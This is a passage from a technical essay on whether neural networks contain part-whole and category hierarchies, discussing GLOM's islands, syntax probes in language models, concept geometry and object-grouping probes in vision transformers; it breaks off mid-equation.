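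This is a fair description of the model only if the small differences within each island don't matter. Ayonrinde and colleagues require the loss to stay within a set tolerance after compression, which is a better test than how close the vectors are to each other. In the collapse described earlier, the vectors would be close enough to look like one perfect island, but the tiny differences between them would carry all the information about the image.

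A short message can still be unreadable, like a compressed file opened in a text editor. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each feature separately and explain several together by adding up their separate explanations. Trees of features can meet this requirement if each tree makes sense by itself. GLOM's islands would reduce the number of vectors, but each vector would still be a dense list of 512 numbers.

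The friend also needs a decoder to turn the message back into embeddings. Over a large dataset, the decoder adds little to the total length, because the same decoder works for every input. But GLOM's equivalent of the decoder is the set of networks that convert one level into another, and these networks would be much of what makes GLOM hard for a person to understand.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. The autoencoder with the shortest descriptions had features that looked like pen strokes. Denser ones had features that looked like small fragments of digits or points, and the sparsest had features close to whole digits. Strokes seem the most sensible parts of a digit, but the researchers judged this by eye and did not test whether people understood the stroke features better.

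They also compared two ways of encoding a category and its members. Let H(p) be the average number of bits needed to report a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p. Suppose 20 per cent of inputs contain an animal, and half of these animals are birds. An autoencoder can have one latent for birds and another for all other animals, never active together, or it can have a latent for animals and report whether the animal is a bird only when there is one:

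- separate latents: H(0.1) + H(0.1) ≈ 0.938 bits per input
- hierarchy: H(0.2) + 0.2 × H(0.5) ≈ 0.922 bits per input

The hierarchical code is always shorter, because the separate code uses bits to allow for a combination that never occurs. But the saving is only 2 per cent here, and it would be less than 0.1 per cent if animals and birds were both ten times rarer. Most features in sparse autoencoders are rare, so brevity alone gives little reason to prefer a hierarchy of categories. The separate latents are also sparser, with an average of 0.2 active per input instead of 0.3. Brevity is a much stronger reason to prefer islands, because they remove whole copies of long vectors.

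### Editing the general case

A hierarchy could also make a model easier to edit. With thousands of unordered features, someone who wants to suppress everything to do with tennis has to find the features for rackets, serves and courts one by one. If those features were grouped under a general "tennis" feature, suppressing that one might be enough.

Hinton's scheme for categories would allow this if the network stores its knowledge of birds in the outgoing weights of units that are active for every bird. Changing those weights would affect sparrows and gulls, but it might not affect penguins, because their more specific units can override the general ones. An editor would therefore need to know the exceptions in advance. Grandien and colleagues found a related weakness in sparse autoencoders. Even when a general latent and a specific one are both active, their strengths are poorly correlated.

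In a part-whole hierarchy, a researcher might replace a truck's object vector with a bus's. Every patch of the truck has its own copy of that vector, so the researcher would have to change every copy. The part vectors would still predict a truck, and the next few updates could restore the original object vector. The researcher would probably have to hold the new vector fixed while the part vectors adjusted to it.

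### What the parse leaves hidden

Islands can show that B, C and D have joined to make one object without showing why. The knowledge of how wheels relate to trucks is in the weights of the networks between levels, and researchers would still need other methods to analyze these networks. GLOM would make that analysis better defined, because each network has a known function, such as predicting an object from a part.

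Islands also do not prove that the model uses the grouping. GLOM's attention and training push vectors towards agreement, and Hinton describes the results as "echo chambers". He also stresses that GLOM forms its clusters rather than discovering them in fixed data, so a neat island may partly reflect the pressure to agree.

Ayonrinde and colleagues distinguish interpreting a feature as a result of the input, by looking at what activates it, from interpreting it as a cause of the output, by changing it and watching what happens. Inspecting islands does only the first. Suppose a classifier attached to GLOM correctly labels the toy truck. Its answer might depend on the arrangement of body and wheels, or on the texture of one tyre, and the islands alone wouldn't show which. A researcher could replace every vector in an island with the island's average and check that the answer stays the same.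 If it does, the differences within islands don't matter to that answer. The researcher could then give the wheel patches the background's vectors and see whether the answer changes as the parse would predict.

### Do hierarchies help people?

The evidence that a visible hierarchy helps people understand a model better is thin. Wittenmayer and colleagues linked two latents as parent and child if at least 75 per cent of the child's total activation fell on patches where the parent was also active. They asked people to rate how closely related the concepts were in 990 linked pairs and 110 random ones. After they removed raters who had given high scores to random pairs, the remaining 158 judged most of the linked pairs mostly or fully related.

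That is encouraging about the links, but "related" is a weak standard. Two siblings, such as a racket and a tennis ball, are related without either being a part or a type of the other. To check the direction of the links, Wittenmayer and colleagues gave 1,000 linked pairs to a language model. The model rated both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent-child relation in 376 of these. Its direction matched the link's in 300 of the 376, or about 80 per cent, but nearly half of the coherent pairs had no clear direction. Nobody in the study worked with the same concepts as a flat list, so the study can't show whether the hierarchy helped.

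Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) compared hierarchical with flat explanations in *HiBRIDGE*, though for a robot's choices in conversation, not for embeddings. One of their models chose whom to address and what kind of remark to make in a single step. Another broke the choice into stages, such as deciding whether to speak to one person or everyone, and whether to start a topic or respond. They fitted decision trees to imitate each model, then used the trees to write explanations for 20 people who watched clips of the robot.

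In 80 side-by-side comparisons, people chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times and the flat one 23 times, but their average satisfaction ratings, 3.59 and 3.34, didn't differ significantly. Neither kind of explanation helped people predict the robot's behaviour better than having no explanation. Nigro and colleagues point out that the task was hard, since several remarks were often plausible, and 20 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. They also cite an earlier study of text classifiers in which people found hierarchical explanations easier to interpret.

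People may prefer an explanation even if it doesn't help them understand the model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes user studies in which explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across studies of trust, usability, understanding and performance. A clean parse of an image could be especially persuasive because it looks like what the viewer already sees.

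The most practical success comes from Boggust and colleagues, who worked with three language-model researchers and four medical experts. The medical experts used a hierarchy of diagnoses to examine a clinical dataset, and found diseases whose classification in the dataset differed from the World Health Organization's standards. But the experts already knew the name of every node in that hierarchy, and GLOM's islands would not come with such names.

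## What hierarchy can probes find in language models?

A language model learns to predict words without being shown parse trees. If its embeddings contain trees anyway, some of the structure that Hinton wanted to build in may already be there, and the right transformation could reveal it. Researchers have mostly looked for the syntax of sentences and the ranking of concepts from general to specific, though a few have looked for parts and wholes.

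### Measuring distances in a tree

Most of the work on syntax uses dependency trees, which link words directly to one another and have no separate nodes for phrases. In "dogs chase cats", the verb is the root and each noun is one link away from it. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" and "cats" are two apart.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a simple transformation of a model's embeddings reproduces these distances. Their structural probe is a single matrix, B. If h_i and h_j are the embeddings of two words at some layer, the probe predicts their distance in the tree as

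(B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j)),

which is the squared length of the difference between the embeddings after B has transformed it. Training adjusts B to reduce the average gap between predicted and true distances, over all pairs of words in a collection of hand-parsed sentences. The language model itself stays frozen.

Suppose the embeddings have three numbers, and the third records whether the word names an animal:

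dogs = (1, 0, 3), chase = (0, 0, 0), cats = (0, 1, 3).

The squared distance from "chase" to either noun is 10, while the nouns are only 2 apart. Linking the closest words would join "dogs" to "cats", because the number that marks animals outweighs the two that encode syntax. If B keeps the first two numbers and discards the third, the squared distances become 1 from the verb to each noun and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree. A program can then recover the tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

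Squared distances can represent trees that ordinary distances can't. With ordinary distances, two nouns that are each 1 from the verb and 2 from each other have to lie on a straight line with the verb in the middle. A third dependent, such as "yesterday", can't then be 1 from the verb and 2 from both nouns. With squared distances, each new dependent can have its own perpendicular direction, so any tree fits if there are enough dimensions. Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances also worked better in practice.

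They trained probes on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed collection of newspaper text, and counted the percentage of true links that the recovered trees contained:

| What the probe reads | Links recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing: join each word to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0: each word without its context | 26.8 |
| An untrained network on top of ELMo's layer 0 | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
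| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

ELMo is a 2018 language model that reads text with recurrent networks instead of attention. Nearly half of the links join neighbouring words, so a score of 50 per cent means little. The most informative comparison is between ELMo's layer 1 and the untrained network, which has the same capacity but random weights. Training raises the score by about 17 points.

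A second probe used the squared length of each word's transformed embedding to predict the word's depth in the tree. With layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified the root of the sentence 90 per cent of the time. The trees also occupy only a small part of the embedding space. Although BERT-large's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, the probes did no better when B kept more than 64 or 128.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion blog post, explains why a model that only predicts words might need to represent syntax trees. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one out of food. In the sentence's syntax tree, "was" is one link from "chef" and four from "store". A model that represents these distances can more easily predict that the chef will stock up on ingredients and return to the restaurant, rather than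 look for food at another store.

### Why a tree of distances is not a set of islands

The probe's geometry differs from the one Hinton proposed. In "the dog chased the cat", "the" is one link from "dog", and "dog" is one link from "chased". The probe is trained to place both pairs equally far apart, so no wider gap sets "the dog" apart as a phrase.

But islands can be hidden in such a space. Give each of the sentence's four links its own direction and start from the verb:

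| | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four numbers | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| First and third only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row reproduces every distance in the tree. The middle row has three islands, "the dog", "chased" and "the cat". The bottom row has two, the subject "the dog" and the verb phrase "chased the cat". Each row is a level of a hierarchy much like GLOM's, and reaching it only requires dropping some directions.

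For this to be useful, the same directions would have to have the same role in every sentence. The structural probe uses only distances, so it doesn't require that. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) added the requirement with a polar probe, which uses the distance between two words to predict whether they are linked, and the direction from one to the other to predict the type of link, such as subject or object. If articles always lie in roughly the same direction from their nouns, removing that direction would merge every article with its noun.

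The two codes can't both be exact. If both articles in the example lie in the same direction from their nouns, the squared distance between them is 2, although they are four links apart in the tree. The minimum spanning tree is unchanged, because every true link has a squared length of 1 and every other pair has a squared distance of at least 2. Nested clauses cause more trouble. In "The dog that the cat chased slept", one subject is inside another, so keeping only the subject direction doesn't isolate one level of the tree.

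Dependency trees also leave out many phrases. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) compared them with constituency trees, which have a node for each phrase and are the kind that GLOM's islands would represent. Constituency trees contain 97 per cent of the groupings in dependency trees, but dependency trees contain only 54 per cent of those in constituency trees. The study found that linear probes could recover constituency structure from four language models, and that this information was spread over many neurons, so inspecting neurons one at a time would miss it.

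The clearest evidence of phrases at several levels comes from an artificial language, where the experimenters know the correct tree of every sentence. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained GPT-style models on text from a formal grammar and used probes to recover the phrases containing each token at five levels. Early in training, accuracy for one model was 99.5 per cent at the lowest level and between 57 and 84 per cent at the other four. Much later in training, it was 100, 97, 93, 83 and 79 per cent, from the lowest level to the highest. The probes found the ends of phrases with at least 98 per cent accuracy at every level. A single embedding can therefore hold information about both the small and large phrases its token belongs to, somewhat like a GLOM column. The experiments did not test whether all the tokens of a phrase share a vector, which would make the phrases visible without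 a probe.

### Where the recovered trees go wrong

An average score doesn't show which links a probe gets right. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues trained structural and polar probes on BERT-large and two larger models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They then generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

Probe accuracy fell most when linked words were far apart in the sentence. In sentences such as "the mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding competing nouns. Three words of separation lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree, and for links ten levels down, the probes did about as well as the untransformed embeddings.

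The probes made errors when a competing noun stood next to the verb. In "the mouse by the cat moves", they tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and wrong parses outnumbered right ones. People make related errors, such as choosing a verb form to match the nearest noun, but they don't usually fail on sentences this simple.

These errors could come from the probe or the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards such links. The model might also store syntax in a nonlinear form that a single matrix can't recover, or it might not represent the whole tree. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's, although both used the same embeddings, so the probes cause at least some of the errors.

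*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored about 40 types of link separately in five models, ranging from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B. In all five, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of separation and then levelled off. The best scores went to links that involve a small, fixed set of words, such as the "was" in "was eaten". Links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the worst. Frequency doesn't explain their low scores, since they are about as common as some links that the probe recovers well.

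Diversity explains part of the probe's difficulty with some types of link. The more varied the embeddings of a link type's heads (the words that other words depend on), the worse the probe does on it, even after allowing for distance. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that a word's head is harder to locate when the possible heads lie in many different directions. None of the patterns appeared when they ran the same analyses on a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on text with shuffled word order. The patterns therefore depend on word order and not only on which words occur together.

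In a working GLOM, a phrase would form an island whatever its words or length. In these models, though, how easily a probe can read a grammatical relation depends on the particular words and how far apart they are. The models in these two studies are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The developers of the strongest models don't publish their embeddings, so outsiders can't check whether those models show the same pattern.

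Trees also seem to develop across a model's layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the structural probe layer by layer, and Vigneaux and colleagues describe the result as BERT building the tree from the bottom up. GLOM's levels would also pass information up from small units to large ones. But GLOM would keep every level in its own section of the embedding at every step, so a reader would not need to know which layer to check for each phrase.

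### What a probe's score can't establish

A probe is itself a trained model, and a flexible one can learn the task instead of reading the answer from the embeddings. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. To test a probe for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising the label for each word, which it can identify from the embedding. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. If a probe scored 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on random labels, most of its success could come from memorisation. A control score of 70 per cent would be stronger evidence that the embeddings encode parts of speech.

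The structural probe is fairly safe from this criticism. It is linear, and with 64 output dimensions on BERT-large it has only 65,536 parameters. It also failed on ELMo's context-free layer, so it can't parse from word identities alone. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network would almost certainly recover more links, but they wanted to test a strict claim about the geometry of the embeddings.

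Even at a fixed size, a probe's score depends on how the probe is trained. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) trained a simple parser with the same parameterization as the structural probe, but to get the whole tree right rather than to match distances. The parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more links than the probe in English. Both used the same embeddings, so each score is only a lower bound, from one way of reading them, on how much syntax BERT contains.

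Probes might also rely on meaning. "Cats" is a more likely object of "chase" than "ceilings" is, so knowing which words go together could help a probe recover links. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested this with Jabberwocky sentences, in which invented words replace the real ones but the grammar stays intact. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite it as evidence that probe performance doesn't generalise to such sentences. Yet their own results show that the predictability of the words in a link makes almost no difference, and the 2022 constituency study found phrase structure in nonsensical sentences. These findings may differ partly because a real word in an unlikely place still has a familiar embedding, while an invented word breaks into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data.

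A harder problem, as with islands, is that a model might not use the information that a probe finds. Researchers can again test this by intervening. For example, if the probe attaches "with the telescope" to "the man" in "I saw the man with the telescope", a researcher can change the embeddings until the probe attaches it to "saw", run the remaining layers, and ask the model who had the telescope. If the answer switches from the man to the speaker, and random changes of the same size don't have that effect, the model uses the directions that the probe found.

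*Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2024) tested people and language models with a single example of a sentence with some words deleted, followed by a new sentence to which they had to apply the same rule. Both tended to delete whole phrases, whereas a simple model that used only the words and their positions did not. The researchers could reconstruct a sentence's tree from the deletions. These results show that phrases affect what language models do, but not where the models store them or whether they get them from the geometry that structural probes measure. Only an experiment that changes the embeddings could connect the behaviour to that geometry. Probes of image patches have the same limitation.

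### The test Hinton proposed

If GLOM's approach works for language, researchers should not need a probe to find hierarchy in a model with islands. Hinton proposed to test this with GLOMBERT, his version of BERT with one attention head per level and a contrastive term to encourage islands. He thought it "may be possible to show that GLOMBERT actually does parse sentences".

No published study appears to have carried out this test. One programmer has released code for a small BERT-like model with GLOM's restricted attention and trained it briefly on Wikipedia text. The model predicted missing words slightly better than an untuned standard model, but both did so badly that the comparison is weak evidence. The code leaves out the contrastive term, and nobody checked the trained model for islands or trees.

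The blog post *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* reports clusters of tokens in ordinary transformers (BERT, ALBERT and four sizes of GPT-2). Embeddings collapsed together even faster with random weights than with trained ones, so clustering seems to come from the architecture, as the mathematics of repeated averaging would suggest. Islands that represent phrases would have to follow the grammar of each sentence, and clusters that appear with random weights can't be evidence of that. Testing whether GLOMBERT's islands represent phrases would therefore require comparing them with hand-annotated parse trees and with the clusters of an untrained copy.

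### Directions for concepts

Researchers use different tools to search for is-a hierarchies, because grouping words in a sentence can't reveal that a dog is a mammal. Most of this research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its embedding space, though some features may not be single directions.

The easiest place to study it is a model's output. To predict the next token, a language model takes the final embedding of the context, λ(x), and compares it with a learned vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary:

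P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Moving λ in some direction therefore raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point that way. For a pair of opposites such as male and female, the concept's direction can simply be the difference between them. "Animal" has no natural opposite, so Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to concepts of this kind. They estimated a vector for each concept, with a length as well as a direction, from the tokens that belong to it.

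Their main result is that a general concept's vector is perpendicular to the difference between it and a more specific one. Three short vectors have this property:

animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), dog = (1, 1, 1).

The difference between mammal and animal is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with animal is 0. The difference between dog and mammal is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both mammal and animal. The concepts themselves are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.71 between animal and mammal and 0.82 between mammal and dog.

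There is a reason to expect the step from animal to mammal to be perpendicular to the animal vector. Suppose a model predicts that the next word will be an animal, but not which one. Evidence that the animal is a mammal should change the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" without changing the odds of an animal against a plant. A perpendicular step lets the model make the first change without the second.

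The example closely resembles Hinton's scheme for categories, in which the components of a vector run from general to specific. All animals share the first number, mammals also share the second, and only the third picks out dogs. But Hinton would assign these roles to groups of units, whereas Park and colleagues' result concerns directions that could lie at any angle to the units, so a person would have to find the directions before reading anything from them. Hinton's scheme also allows overlapping categories that don't form a tree. A dog can share some components with wolves because both are canines, and others with cats because both are pets. The functional argument still applies to each chain of categories separately, but no single ordering from general to specific covers them all.

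Park and colleagues tested their predictions on the Gemma and LLaMA-3 model families, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The measured angles agreed with the predictions. The researchers also found that a set of alternative categories forms the corners of a simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. Four kinds of animal, for example, would form the corners of a tetrahedron, each equally far from the others.

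### What random vectors would do

Agreement with a prediction is only impressive if the prediction could have failed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this one could not have, because the perpendicular directions and the simplices are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". According to its authors' post about the work, the patterns occur "practically everywhere", including where there should be no hierarchy.

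Whether this is right depends on the relation and on how the vectors were made. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Four random vectors of equal length therefore form a nearly regular tetrahedron, even though they represent nothing. Likewise, a random vector for "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the difference between random vectors for "mammal" and "bird".

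The main result is different. If the vectors for animal and mammal are independent and have length 1, then

animal · (mammal − animal) ≈ 0 − 1 = −1.

The cosine is about −0.71, which is nowhere near perpendicular. Independent random vectors would fail this test.

But the vectors for animal and mammal are not independent, because the tokens used to estimate mammal are also among those used to estimate animal. Suppose, for simplicity, that each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and that the vocabulary has only four animals, with perpendicular vectors:

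dog = (1, 0, 0, 0), cat = (0, 1, 0, 0), sparrow = (0, 0, 1, 0), gull = (0, 0, 0, 1).

Then mammal is (½, ½, 0, 0) and animal is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Subtracting animal from mammal gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), whose dot product with animal is 0. This calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean, so replacing the four animals with "teapot", "Tuesday", "gravel" and "envy" and calling the first two a subcategory gives the same result.

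| Relation | Independent random concept vectors | Averages over nested sets of random word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative categories form a simplex | Yes | Yes, if the sets are the same size |
| Animal is perpendicular to mammal minus bird | Yes | Yes |
| Animal is perpendicular to mammal minus animal | No, cosine about −0.71 | Yes |
| Mammal minus animal is perpendicular to dog minus mammal | No, cosine about −0.5 | Yes |

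Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator than an average, and they first rescale the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in all directions. That rescaling should make unrelated words closer to perpendicular, and so more like the random vectors in the table. The angles are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy of animals, since an arbitrary hierarchy of words would produce them too.

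A better test would estimate the animal vector from some animal words, such as "dog", "cat" and "sparrow", and check whether the vector for a word left out, such as "gull", points partly along it. If the word vectors were random, the left-out word's dot product with the average of the others would be about zero. This tests whether the category exists, which comparing angles assumes.

### Hierarchy from the company words keep

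There is better evidence that the similarities between word vectors follow a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) starts from how often words appear near one another in text. The words "dog" and "cat" appear in similar passages, and both share more contexts with "sparrow" than with "spanner". The paper predicts that these statistics alone should arrange word vectors in a pattern it calls hierarchical splitting geometry.

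The prediction concerns principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much a set of vectors varies along them. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 between dog and cat, 0.8 between sparrow and gull, and 0.4 between either mammal and either bird. If we subtract the average of the four vectors, the largest component separates the mammals from the birds. The other two separate dog from cat and sparrow from gull. Each has a fifth as much variance as the first, so the components run from coarse distinctions to fine ones.

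The study found this pattern in word2vec, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word from nearby words, and then in the representations of large language models. It concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. The ordering from general to specific resembles the one Hinton wanted and appears without anyone designing it. A person could in principle use the leading components as an overview of a group of concepts and add later ones for detail.

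This works for a chosen set of words in a known part of WordNet. An embedding in the middle of a language model also contains grammar, position and the rest of the context, and it doesn't come with a list of related concepts to compare it with. Most of the evidence so far is about the vocabulary's vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle a concept that takes several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", a baseball player. Its own method learns a linear map from the embedding of a specific concept at an earlier layer to the embedding of its parent at a later one.

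That study separates three possible findings that are easy to confuse: a map recovers the parent correctly, the map's geometry reveals how the model organises its concepts, and an edit to the parent has consistent effects throughout the hierarchy. The last is the hardest to establish. If someone edits Babe Ruth from a baseball player into an opera singer, the model should also treat him as a musician and no longer as an athlete. An edit that only makes the model output "opera singer" would show that the direction can steer one answer, not that the model stores a connected hierarchy there.

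### Parts and wholes in word vectors

Part-whole relations are closest to what Hinton had in mind, but language models represent them less uniformly than one might expect. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (Proietti and Lenci, 2025) looked for a direction meaning "part of" in the input and output vectors of Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The study took about 2,000 parts of everyday objects from two datasets, one based on people's descriptions of objects. For each pair, such as wheel and car, it subtracted the whole's vector from the part's. To test a pair, it used the average difference across all the other pairs as the "part of" direction.

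If the model had a general representation of the relation, nearly every pair should line up with this direction. Between 69 and 73 per cent had a positive dot product with it, compared with the half expected for unrelated pairs. But only 10 to 14 per cent scored higher than the highest-scoring random pair, and some pointed clearly the wrong way.

Proietti and Lenci got different results when they computed a separate direction for each class: birds, mammals, vehicles and buildings. A class's pairs had an average dot product of between 32 and 44 with its own direction, and between −2 and 9 with the directions of other classes. They concluded that the model encodes something like "part of a bird" and "part of a vehicle", but no general relation that covers both.

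Even the narrower conclusion may be too strong. All the wholes in the bird class are birds, so subtracting them puts the same "not a bird" component into every difference. Subtracting "gull" from "teapot" would produce that component too, and the result might align with the bird direction even though a teapot isn't part of a gull. Comparing real parts with unrelated objects, using the same birds as wholes, would show how much of the alignment comes from the part-whole relation. Proietti and Lenci themselves think most of the alignment comes from similarity between the wholes.

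The models' answers were also inconsistent. A system that understands the relation should accept that a wheel is part of a car and reject that a car is part of a wheel. GPT-4, the best model they tested, did both for at most 69 per cent of the pairs in the harder dataset. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current systems. The vector analysis did not cover GPT-4.

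Word vectors can contain the general fact that cars have wheels, but GLOM is meant to record which patches of a particular image belong to which wheel. The nearest equivalent in language is a text that describes one particular arrangement of things. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) gave language models such descriptions, for example of objects to the left of or above one another, and trained polar probes to recover the arrangement from the embeddings. In these probes, distance shows which objects the text relates directly, and direction shows how they are related. The paper reports that a linear transformation is enough to decode these structures. The probe still has to learn that transformation from labelled examples, whereas Hinton hoped that people could find the structure by comparing the vectors directly.

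## Do vision transformers already group patches into parts and wholes?

Hinton wanted the patches of one object to have nearly the same vector, at each of several levels, so that people could see the grouping by comparing vectors. An ordinary vision transformer might hold the same information in a form that only a trained probe can read, or might hold it for whole objects but not for their parts. Researchers have tested this mostly on pairs of patches.

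### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge from the embeddings of two patches whether the patches lie on the same object, a property they call IsSameObject. They used photographs from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects by hand, and divided each one into 1,369 patches.

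The simplest probe is linear:

σ(w·x + w·y + b),

where training sets the vector w and the number b, and σ turns any number into a probability. This probe scores each patch separately and adds the scores, which is a poor way to detect a match. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 1 for patches on a dog and −1 for patches on a cat. Two dog patches add up to 2, two cat patches to −2, and a mixed pair to 0. No cut-off puts 2 and −2 on one side and 0 on the other. Multiplying the numbers works at once, because both matching pairs give 1 and the mixed pair gives −1.

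Quadratic probes multiply. The diagonal version multiplies each entry of x by the same entry of y:

σ(Σ_i w_i x_i y_i + b).

The full version can multiply any entry by any other, using a symmetric matrix W:

σ(xᵀWy + b).

It can therefore find a match along directions that don't line up with single units. Factoring W into two smaller matrices, W₁ᵀW₂, also lets the probe compare low-dimensional projections of the two embeddings, much as attention compares a query with a key.

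A pointwise probe assigns each patch to an object before comparing patches. It maps x to probabilities p over a fixed set of classes or object identities, maps y to q in the same way, and scores the pair as Σ_c p_c q_c.

In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward. Li and colleagues think pointwise probes do worse because mapping an embedding to discrete classes discards information. For example, if a probe gives a patch equal probabilities of having two identities, (0.5, 0.5), an identical patch gets the same probabilities and the pair scores only 0.5. A quadratic probe can still detect the match. If the classes are kinds of object, two different sheep are both classed as "sheep" and score near 1. If the classes are identities, the probe needs a rule for which object in each new image is number three, which is the difficulty Hinton saw in having several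 universal capsules. A quadratic probe avoids this difficulty because whether two patches match means the same thing in every image.

Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. The table shows how far the quadratic probe improved on that:

| Model | What it learned from | Best accuracy (%) | Share of baseline errors removed (%) | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
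|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of one image | 90.2 | 64 | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | Image labels | 84.2 | 42 | 0.39 |
| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 82.9 | 38 | 0.65 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3 | 14 | 0.13 |

### Does filling in gaps teach a model to group?

The low score of the masked autoencoder (MAE) raises some doubt about GLOM, because Hinton planned to train GLOM mainly the same way, by having it fill in missing regions. But MAE does much better on other tests.

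Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained the same kind of quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs placed only a few pixels apart. Of the seven models they tested, MAE gave the highest score, 99.0 per cent, compared with about 50 for guessing. When they rotated or shuffled the patches so that the outlines no longer joined up, the best score fell to 87.3 per cent. The model therefore uses the continuity of an outline as well as closeness and similar colour. They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly from one patch to its neighbour when the outline continues across the border.

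Continuity is one of the Gestalt principles, which describe how people group what they see. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, looked for several of these principles in MAE. One test image was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Some of MAE's attention heads separated the triangle from its surroundings when the discs lined up, but not when they were turned. In a second test, models had to pick out an intact photograph from two versions with the same local textures in a scrambled arrangement. MAE and CLIP did better than models trained on labels, and some self-supervised models did better than people. Further training on labels made the models worse at this test. These results are good evidence that filling in gaps teaches a model about global arrangement, but weaker evidence for Hinton's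 kind of structure, since separating a figure from its background takes only one division of the image.

*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on photographs. The researchers placed two dots on each photograph and asked 72 students whether both were on the same object. The students were right 90 per cent of the time. A small network that read the final-layer embeddings of the patches under the two dots was right 91.9 per cent of the time with DINOv3, 80.7 per cent with MAE, and 71 to 72 per cent with transformers trained on labels.

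MAE beats the supervised models here but came last in the earlier table. The choice of layer may explain part of the reversal, because Li and colleagues used each model's best layer, and their supervised model peaked well before the last one. The readouts also differ, and Adeli and colleagues' small network can find patterns that a quadratic probe can't. So the 76.3 per cent shows that MAE's grouping is hard to read in photographs, not that it is absent.

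### Can people see the grouping without a probe?

Li and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained only a cut-off on the distance between two embeddings and counted any closer pair as one object. The accuracy was 77.2 per cent, less than 5 points above the baseline. Most of what the quadratic probe found is in directions that have little effect on an ordinary comparison of embeddings.

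*Objects as Addresses* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which all pairs of patches come from objects of the same category in the same image, such as two zebras. Each same-object pair is matched with a different-object pair separated by the same distance in the same direction, so neither category nor closeness distinguishes them. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. Across eight models, embedding similarity reached only 0.55 to 0.63. The best comparisons inside single attention heads, using queries, keys or attention weights, reached 0.62 to 0.81.

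Some of these heads contain something quite like an island. If A_ij is the attention that patch i pays to patch j, and p_j is the position of patch j in the grid, the average position that patch i attends to is

μ_i = Σ_j A_ij p_j.

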